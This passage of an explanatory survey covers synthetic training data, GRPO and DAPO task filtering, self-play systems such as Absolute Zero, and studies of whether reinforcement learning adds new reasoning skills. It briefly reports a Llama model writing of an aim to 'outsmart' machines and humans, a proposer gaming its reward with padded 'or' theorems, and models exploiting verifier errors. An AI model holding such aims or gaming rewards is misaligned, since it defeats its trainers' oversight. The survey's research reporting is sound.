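Teacher models can also produce unsuitable training data. *Montessori-Instruct* (2024) notes that synthetic data for a single task often lack variety, while general synthetic data can lead student models to copy superficial patterns. Its method tailors the teacher's output to the student.

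### Learning from its own writing

A model can improve by training on its own writing, at least briefly, even without a filter or a stronger teacher. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, gave models only the marker that opens a text and let them write whatever came next. They then trained each model on 5 million tokens of this writing, making very small changes to its parameters.

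Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Some gains lasted throughout training, but the largest gain on school mathematics appeared early and then faded. Training on the same amount of ordinary human text didn't produce these gains. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, improved only on multiple-choice tests of comprehension and knowledge. It did no better at mathematics and got worse at programming.

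The researchers also trained the small Qwen model on text from other models. Its own writing helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger relative. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model, helped less, and the researchers think this is because its developers had trained it differently. Llama's text helped least and often did harm. Qwen's text helped Llama no more than Llama's own writing did, so Qwen's text wasn't better in general.

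The researchers checked some simpler explanations. Text that resembled the school mathematics questions was no more useful than text that didn't. At one setting, the small Qwen model's own text and Llama's were almost equally predictable to it, yet only its own text improved its reasoning. The researchers concluded that self-training brings out abilities a model already has, provided the text is compatible with that model. They call compatibility a hypothesis, and they didn't measure how this works inside the network.

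A separate experiment suggests that the models weren't simply repeating their training text. After self-training, researchers could extract 34 memorised passages from Pythia-6.9B, a research model whose training data are public, down from about 540. Its scores on two reasoning tests rose by about 2.5 and 1.5 points.

This is consistent with the experiments on collapse, because Alemohammad and colleagues trained an existing model gently for one round, while collapse develops as each generation learns from the errors of the last. Their results are also weak evidence against distillation in general, because the study compared unprompted writing rather than a strong teacher's answers to chosen questions.

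### Cheaper learning or new skills?

Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human text, so their results can't show skills beyond human text. The results do suggest that models can learn more from the existing stock. If the five- to tenfold speed-up held for the largest models and training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the speed-up would make up for about two to two and a half years of growth.

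Synthetic text might still teach skills that are only implicit in its sources. Abreu and colleagues' models were much better at joining two facts when they wrote out the intermediate one first. A developer could save many such answers and train a new model on them. The new model might then answer at once, and go on to combine those answers into longer chains. No source would have contained the combined facts, although together the sources implied them. AlphaGo Zero's network stored the results of its search in a similar way. The method depends on the answers being right, because the new model would learn a wrong combination as easily as a correct one.

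## How is training data chosen to match what a model can already do?

Developers mostly choose tasks that the model solves some of the time. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers each task several times, a verifier checks the answers, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The verifier can be a program, a test suite, a proof checker or another model. If the verifier accepts all of the answers to a task or none of them, the model usually learns nothing from it. The most useful tasks therefore change as the model improves.

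### One round of training

A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe a round of it roughly as follows:

1. The training software draws a task, such as "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?"
2. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
3. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer that ends in 47 and 0 to the rest.
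4. The software compares each reward with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage. For answer i with reward R_i, it is

A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. If two of eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same number. Training can therefore reinforce a mistaken step if the answer happens to end correctly.

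The model trains on its own answers. Its answers change somewhat after each update, so the training distribution changes with the model even when the tasks stay the same. The tasks often still come from people. *DAPO* (2025), which introduces a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 17,000 math problems taken from the web and competition sites.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

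When all the answers in a group get the same reward, each one equals the average and there is nothing to compare. If the model solves a task with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance of getting at least one right answer and one wrong one is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The last column of the table shows the average number of answers a model has to write before it has produced both a right one and a wrong one, calculated with the formula 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

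| Success rate | Usable groups of 8 | Usable groups of 64 | Answers needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 100 |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | 20 |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% | 3 |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 100 |

Usable groups also differ in how much they teach. Bay and Yearick proved that, for rewards of 0 and 1, a GRPO update equals the contrast between the right and wrong answers multiplied by

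σ = √(k(G − k))/G

where k is the number of right answers. In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 when four answers are right, 0.33 when one is right and 0 when all or none are. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out some safeguards that real systems add, such as limits on how far one update can move the model.

Bay and Yearick applied the first formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. On average, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. Llama had failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems and succeeded on all 64 for 7%, and Bay and Yearick treat these problems as useless at any group size. That is too pessimistic, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail 64 times in a row about half the time.

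### Filtering tasks by success rate

*DAPO* discards every task whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, then draws more tasks until the batch is full. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They added five improvements to GRPO one at a time. This filter came last and raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five. However, they tested only one order, so the filter might have helped less without the other four.

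The filter requires extra sampling, because the model writes answers that the software then discards. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that researchers usually report progress per update, which leaves out the discarded answers, though there are sometimes several times as many of them as the updates use. *DAPO* argues that the filter need not slow training much, since most of the time is spent waiting for the longest answers. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, filtering raised success on the hardest quarter of tasks fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation gave each task a single success rate that improved independently of the others, so it leaves out any benefit that practice on one task has for another.

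*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result. With groups of eight answers, accuracy peaked around the 75th step, and after that the model did better without the filter. The paper attributes this to the filter sometimes removing the right answers to a task and leaving only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's published rule drops whole groups, so the experiment may have tested a somewhat different method.

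Filtering also tends to discard the hard tasks from which a model has most to learn. With a 1% success rate and groups of eight answers, the software throws away 92% of the groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore has the model write more answers to harder tasks. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the signal of a very large group takes 11 answers when the success rate is 50%, but 69 when it is 5%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) points out that when the success rate is below 50%, filtering also increases the average penalty on a wrong answer more than the average reward for a right one. The paper argues that the model then learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has already given.

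### Curricula and generated levels

A curriculum changes the difficulty of tasks during training. A developer can fix the order in advance, but the model may be ready for harder tasks earlier or later than expected. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead measures the model's success rate on tasks at every step and fills each batch with those whose success rate falls between a lower and an upper limit.

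Software can also rewrite tasks to suit the model. In *Synthetic Data RL*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description of a subject and some relevant passages, and had it write 500 questions with answers. Qwen2.5-7B attempted them, and GPT-4o then wrote harder versions of the questions Qwen solved and easier versions of those it failed. From the full set, the researchers kept the 500 that Qwen solved least often, ranking those it never solved last because their answers might be wrong. Reinforcement learning on these 500 raised Qwen's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 62.5% to 91.7%. Adding 100 human-written examples raised it by only another 0.4 points.

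The result from Guo and colleagues is good evidence that a few hundred well-chosen questions can replace a large human-written set in a familiar subject. It is weaker evidence that adapting the questions to the model helps, because GPT-4o, a stronger model, supplied both the questions and the answers. The study also measured difficulty only once, before training, so the questions didn't change as the model improved.

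These ideas are older than reasoning models. Minqi Jiang and colleagues developed prioritized level replay for video games with randomly generated levels. The training software records how far an agent's results on each level differed from the agent's predictions, and returns most often to levels with large errors, where the agent probably has most left to learn. Replay reuses levels the agent has already seen, while researchers in unsupervised environment design had a program generate new levels to suit the agent, such as difficult but solvable mazes. In related work from 2017 and 2018, one program set goals for another in navigation and control tasks. Later self-play methods for language models have the same two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them.

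### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model play both roles, with a Python interpreter as the verifier. Each task is built around a short program, an input and the output that the program gives. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The model practises three types of task:

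- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it. Here [6] would be as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The interpreter also tests it on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

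For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The interpreter runs the program on the input to get the output, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. The interpreter also rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. The solver then attempts the task, and the interpreter checks its answer.

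The solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reward the proposer, the software has the solver attempt the task several times and calculates its success rate s:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.75, and one that it gets right in six receives 0.25. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. In GRPO, by contrast, the solver learns most from tasks that it gets right half the time.

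The system started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It stored each valid new task and showed the proposer a few stored tasks with an instruction to write something different. The table compares its results with those of models trained on human-curated problems. All the models began as versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
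|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero, from the Coder version | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero, from the ordinary version | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 in code | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 in mathematics and code | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

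Absolute Zero had the best average, but part of its lead comes from the model it started with. When it started from the ordinary version of Qwen, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did, it scored nearly two points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. The two models in the table that practised on mathematics problems also remained better at mathematics than Absolute Zero.

The improvement in mathematics is still impressive, because the model practised only on code. Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points in mathematics when it started from the Coder version, whereas two models trained from that version on 22,000 curated coding problems gained 3.6 and 4.6. Larger models gained more, with the average score rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated mathematics problems.

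Rewarding the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average score fell from 46.8 for the ordinary version to 45.4. Removing past tasks from the proposer's instructions lowered it by 3 points, perhaps because the new tasks were less varied. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising on a wide range of checked tasks rather than from training the proposer to get the difficulty right.

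"Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning. Qwen had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, and the researchers chose the three types of task. They also warned that such systems still need oversight. The Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", though a single example doesn't show whether self-play caused this.

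### Why self-play stalls

Self-play often stalls, although in principle it could continue indefinitely. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), an earlier system called R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds. The proposer's questions look varied, but they increasingly exercise the same few skills. *R-Diverse* measures variety by the skills a question requires rather than by its wording, and its model kept improving for five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that variety stops growing early in training, and that standard measures based on wording miss this.

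*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran self-play for much longer, trying to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof. It used three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built to prove theorems in Lean: a solver, a proposer and a Guide. In each round, the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem still unproved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one, which the solver also attempted. The Guide scored how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem was.

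The proposer's reward was this score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is again the solver's success rate. The proposer got no reward for theorems that the solver never proved or for the easiest 30% in each batch. This method passed the projected limit of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. After 8 million attempts, self-play had proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had not proved after 4 million attempts.

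After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. But the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem it hadn't yet proved, so the comparison favours it. The researchers also measured success on the theorems used in training, so the result shows self-play can reach difficult targets, but not how well the model would do on new theorems.

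Without the Guide, the proposer could earn its reward easily. More than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length. The solver had more theorems to practise on but proved fewer of the targets. Removing the Guide lowered the projected limit only from 67.1% to 65.5%, so its measured benefit was modest. Linking the new theorems to unproved ones mattered more. With neither the link nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

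Bailey and colleagues also tried leaving the proposer untrained, as the AlphaProof researchers did when they used a fixed model to write practice problems. The solver soon mastered everything this proposer tended to write. Training the solver with a different method made its answers nearly identical from one attempt to the next, so its success rate on most theorems was either 0 or 1, and the proposer earned no reward for either.

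In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared controlling which tasks enter training with improving the reward as ways to keep self-play stable. A strict filter on tasks kept training stable with every reward they tested, even one that only checked whether the solver's answers agreed. Without the filter, none of the rewards did. With the agreement reward, training collapsed faster when the proposer had access to correct answers. Pu and colleagues think this is because the proposer then wrote well-defined tasks, which let the solver quickly settle on the same wrong answer.

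*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. The model writes a problem and code for it, and established mathematical software calculates the best possible result. The model trains only on problems that are valid and useful for learning.

### Choosing ordinary text

Developers can also adapt the text that a model learns to predict. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, dropped fairly quickly, then levelled off. The drop came at different times for different tokens, and the average loss over all tokens followed the familiar smooth curve. This supports the quantization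 model's idea that a smooth curve can hide many separate steps, though the researchers identified when each token was learned rather than which skill it required.

They then used these times to choose text. They trained a 290-million-parameter model, recorded when it learned each of a billion tokens, and ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they went back to step 2,000 and continued training with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The loss on ordinary test text fell 11% faster.

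In a second experiment, the software adjusted the mixture throughout training, favouring passages whose loss it predicted would fall most. The model reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast as one trained on the usual mixture. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, that speedup equals about six weeks of progress.

Both tests used a small model. The software also needs data from an earlier run to predict which passages will be useful, though Wang and colleagues point out that one such run can serve many later runs on the same text. The method is adaptive but not synthetic, since it only changes how often the model sees existing passages. The researchers measured success by loss on ordinary text, so their results show that the model learned faster, but not that it learned different skills.

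### A correct verifier and a first success

Matching tasks to a model's ability doesn't help if the verifier is wrong, and it can make matters worse. Suppose a model never solves a task, but the verifier accepts 5% of its wrong answers. The task then appears to have a 5% success rate. About a third of groups of eight answers would pass DAPO's filter, and training would reinforce whichever wrong answers the verifier accepted. Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer a reward of about 0.95 for such a task. If the verifier marked answers right or wrong at random, the task would appear to have the ideal success rate of 50%. A model can also learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes, which is a separate problem.

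The model must also succeed at least once. If its chance of solving a task is one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer. If the chance is zero, more attempts won't help. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) adds a right answer from earlier in training when all the new ones are wrong, but this requires an earlier success. Training on easier versions of a task can help the model learn to solve it, as in the Lean experiments, if the model can already solve some of them and the skills carry over.

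AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a badly played game usually has a winner, so there were good and bad results to compare from the start. But random text almost never forms a valid proof or a working program, so a language model's first successes at these tasks come from what it has already learned by imitating people.

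## Does reinforcement learning add skills or bring out existing ones?

In most experiments so far, reinforcement learning has mainly made language models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. It can also extend what a model can do, but the best evidence for this comes from a very small model practising on tasks slightly too hard for it. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only brings out existing skills, then human text still largely determines what a model can do, and RLVR affects only how reliably the model does it.

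### Counting successes over many attempts

An ordinary test score can't settle the question. If a model's score rises from 20% to 40%, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may be solving the same problems more often. Researchers therefore let it attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

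pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning one that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning, solves a problem 1% of the time. In 256 attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 80%, the skill looks new to anyone who samples one answer, although the base model already had it in some form.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

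pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 512 answers are right, pass@256 is 75%.

Pass@k can fall for large k even while accuracy in one attempt rises, as in this invented example with two problems.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 60% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0.01% |
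| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

The base model solves problem A often enough for training to reinforce the right approach. It rarely solves problem B, so training seldom has a correct answer to reinforce. As training shifts the model generally towards the style that works on problem A, the model can become even less likely to solve problem B.

### Base models that catch up

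Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR improved models' results in mathematics and programming when they had few attempts at a problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. The range of problems a model could solve tended to narrow as training went on. The base models also sometimes produced the same reasoning that appeared in the trained models' answers. Six popular RLVR methods gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could give a student model patterns of reasoning from its teacher that it didn't have before. The paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

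In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on the 120 problems from four years of the AIME competition.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
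| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Training almost doubled the score when the model had one attempt at each problem, but made no difference when it had 256. An 8-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern. The comparison slightly favours the trained model because its answers were about twice as long. If both models produced roughly the same amount of text, the base model could make 128 attempts to the trained model's 64, and they would solve nearly the same share of problems.

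The trained model's answers were less varied. Across 16 answers to a problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model used 3.2. Extra attempts add less when the answers are similar, though the researchers say they haven't shown that this caused the trained model to lose its lead.

By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can reason through. If training length matters, results from short runs would understate what reinforcement learning can add.

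### What changes in the answers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also looked for where in an answer the improvement arises. They let the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions made up only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself.

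Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, but some were more recognisable, such as a "Wait" before a check for double-counting. However, inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned where a check is useful, which the fixed rules couldn't reproduce.

With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the trained model had learned useful choices that its own pass@256 didn't reflect. The mixture's lead over the base model was about as large, but the 95% interval barely included zero, so it isn't firm evidence of solutions that the base model couldn't find.

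In some experiments, part of the improvement from reinforcement learning is in formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers that appeared inside a particular label. The model sometimes failed because it reached the right number but left out the label, so the researchers graded the answers both with and without the label requirement.

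| | Correct and labelled | Correct, ignoring the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| After a short run | 17.5% | 30.8% |

The model more than tripled its score on the measure that training rewarded, but it reached the right number only slightly more often. Du and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to line breaks, arithmetic signs and the boundaries between steps. When the researchers strengthened these features directly in the base model, it scored about as well as the trained model.

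They also tested whether the base model could already solve the problems that training had apparently fixed. Using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a related model specialised in mathematics, they found 29 GSM8K school problems that it answered wrongly when it always chose the likeliest token, but correctly after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. But these were fairly easy cases, since a single sampled answer from the base model was already correct 23.5% of the time on average. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

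On harder problems, bringing out existing skills seems to explain less of the gain from reinforcement learning. A few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 more difficult problems, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. The remaining 16 points may still come from existing skills that a few examples don't bring out.

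Longer training also increased the share of correct answers, ignoring the label. Du and colleagues restarted training where progress had seemed to stop, and after another 2,000 steps the share had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, which fits the claim in *ProRL*. Judging by the intervals they report for similar tests, there were about 120 problems, so the gain is roughly 13 more correct answers. It was also measured on single attempts, so the model may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally.

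### Tasks just beyond the model's reach

Researchers rarely know exactly what an ordinary language model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training a 100-million-parameter model entirely on artificial arithmetic stories. (Xiang Yue, the third author, is not the Yang Yue of the study above.) A story might give the number of elephants in a valley and ask for the number of animals in a zoo, which takes a series of additions and subtractions to work out. The researchers could set how many operations each problem needed, and they counted an answer as right only if every step was correct.

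The model first learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems the model was trained on. The model could already solve nearly all of these short problems within 128 attempts, so training could only make it more reliable. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. These gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

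Zhang, Neubig and Yue think this reconciles the earlier findings. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which training text covers heavily, while the studies that reported large gains mostly used unusual artificial tasks. That difference probably explains part of the disagreement. But in the AIME experiment, the base model failed on 38% of the problems even after 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@256, although there was plenty of room for improvement. Perhaps too few of the training problems in that experiment were at the right level of difficulty, but nobody has tested that.

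In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much the model had seen of a setting before reinforcement learning. The original training data included one kind of story in problems of every length up to 20 operations, and another kind only in two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds at all lengths. The model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of the second kind when that kind made up 1% of the original training data, but it didn't learn to solve the longer ones when the share was 0.1% or less. Reinforcement learning therefore depended on some earlier imitation, though a small amount was enough.

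This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model past what it learned by imitation, because the researchers controlled all the data and checked every step. But the new ability is a longer combination of operations the model already knew, and the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce a new operation. The model was also tiny and had learned only this arithmetic.

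### Agents that search for information

An agent that uses tools can do things in several steps that it can't do in one. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to look up the director and then search for that person's nationality. If it can search only once, extra attempts don't help unless it can already produce one of the facts without searching.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured pass@k together with the number of searches allowed. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions. One imitated expert sequences of searches, and the other learned by GRPO from whether its final answer was right. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each type each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches where searching was possible.

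| Type of problem | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the reinforcement-learning version and the original model performed about equally well with few attempts, but the reinforcement-learning version pulled ahead as the number of attempts increased. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do on tasks like these searches.

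Their numbers are too small to establish this. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five problems it had previously failed and could no longer solve one other. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The version trained by imitation also solved five more mathematics problems than the original model, although neither version had practised mathematics. Differences of this size may therefore well be chance.

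The contrast with imitation is stronger. The reinforcement-learning version solved nine dependent-search problems that the imitation version missed, and the reverse happened only once. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learned, since both used the same questions. But the reinforcement-learning version also practised much more. It made eight attempts at each question on each of ten passes, or 16,000 in total, whereas the imitation version had 200 demonstrations to copy.

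According to their analysis, reinforcement learning shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, and most of the benefit came from using the retrieved information better rather than from searching for different things. This also complicates the conclusion, since an agent can apparently solve a few more problems by using old strategies more reliably.

### Help from a stronger model

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a small number of solutions from a teacher model. The researchers sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and picked out problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all. In each round, the teacher wrote detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems.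 The model imitated the solutions and then trained with GRPO on a harder selection of problems. The researchers repeated the process three times.

The tests used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two years of AIME problems, and MATH-500. On average, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a starting model failed a problem on all 256 attempts. After training, 226 of these became solvable, while about 38 other cases went from solvable to unsolved.

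The effect of plain RLVR varied widely around the average. Plain RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's pass@256 on MATH-500 by 18 points. For Qwen3-8B, it beat the guided method on two of the three tests.

The starting scores are a more serious concern. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt before their training, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two versions of the model differ, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Scores this low could arise if answers were cut off or the grader couldn't find the final result. In that case, some problems might have become solvable because formatting improved, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues. The pass@1 figures in Cai and colleagues' paper are also inconsistent. One table lists Qwen2.5-7B at 63.9% on MATH-500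 after guided training, and another lists it at 46.1%.

Even if the gains are real, reinforcement learning may not have produced them. The comparison doesn't include a model that imitated the teacher's solutions without practising afterwards, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can add new reasoning patterns. The study adds the suggestion that very few demonstrations might be enough to do this, if they are on the right problems and the model practises afterwards.

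### How much pass@k can show

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k when answers are short. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. If a model can narrow the answer to 50 equally likely numbers, guessing among them raises that chance to 99%. Guessing also helps a model more when its answers vary more. In the AIME experiment, the base model gave 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts and the trained model gave 8.0, so some of the base model's catching up at large k may be luck.

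Checking the reasoning as well as the answer, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did, removes most of this problem. Cai and colleagues cite other studies that also checked the reasoning and reached more favourable conclusions about RLVR. Formal proofs also rule out lucky guesses, so these can't explain the extra theorems that self-play proved in the Lean experiments described earlier.

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have the skill to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that its success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Zhai and colleagues define a model's limit as everything it could solve in unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this includes almost everything, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, so with unrestricted sampling it would eventually write any correct answer by accident. Whether reinforcement learning adds a skill therefore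 depends on how often a model must succeed before training for us to say it already had the skill.

On long tasks, making existing skills more reliable can let a model do something useful that it practically never did before. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It then completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it completes the task 61% of the time, without having learned any new steps. Pass@256 is meant to separate new skills from greater reliability, but here it would rise from 0.4% to almost 100%, and the improvement would be mistaken for a new skill.

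The value of having a correct answer among 256 also depends on whether anyone can identify it. A mathematician with a proof checker can generate many proofs with a base model and keep one that passes. A patient who asks a medical question needs the first answer to be right, and an agent that transfers money usually can't try again. In the last two cases, pass@1 is the relevant measure, and RLVR clearly improves it.

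The models in the 2026 studies above have at most 8 billion parameters, and the one in the controlled study has 100 million. The leading models are far larger and have had much more reinforcement learning. A larger base model probably has more skills to bring out, but it also occasionally succeeds at harder tasks, which gives reinforcement learning more to build on. We therefore can't tell from the small models which effect is stronger in the leading ones.

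### Whether imitation gets in the way

In all these studies, reinforcement learning begins with a model that has already learned by imitation. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the wrong place to start. A model that learns to predict text can often rely on memorised patterns that usually accompany the right answer, instead of learning the method that produces it. Han and colleagues compare the result to a local minimum, a valley where every small step leads uphill even though a deeper valley exists elsewhere. Reinforcement learning works in small steps from answers the model already gives, so it might never reach the deeper valley.

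Researchers at the Improbable AI laboratory tested models on simple algorithms in unfamiliar programming languages. According to the lab's summary, most models scored close to 0% at sorting and copying in one language, even though the prompt included its full syntax and examples. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did noticeably better.

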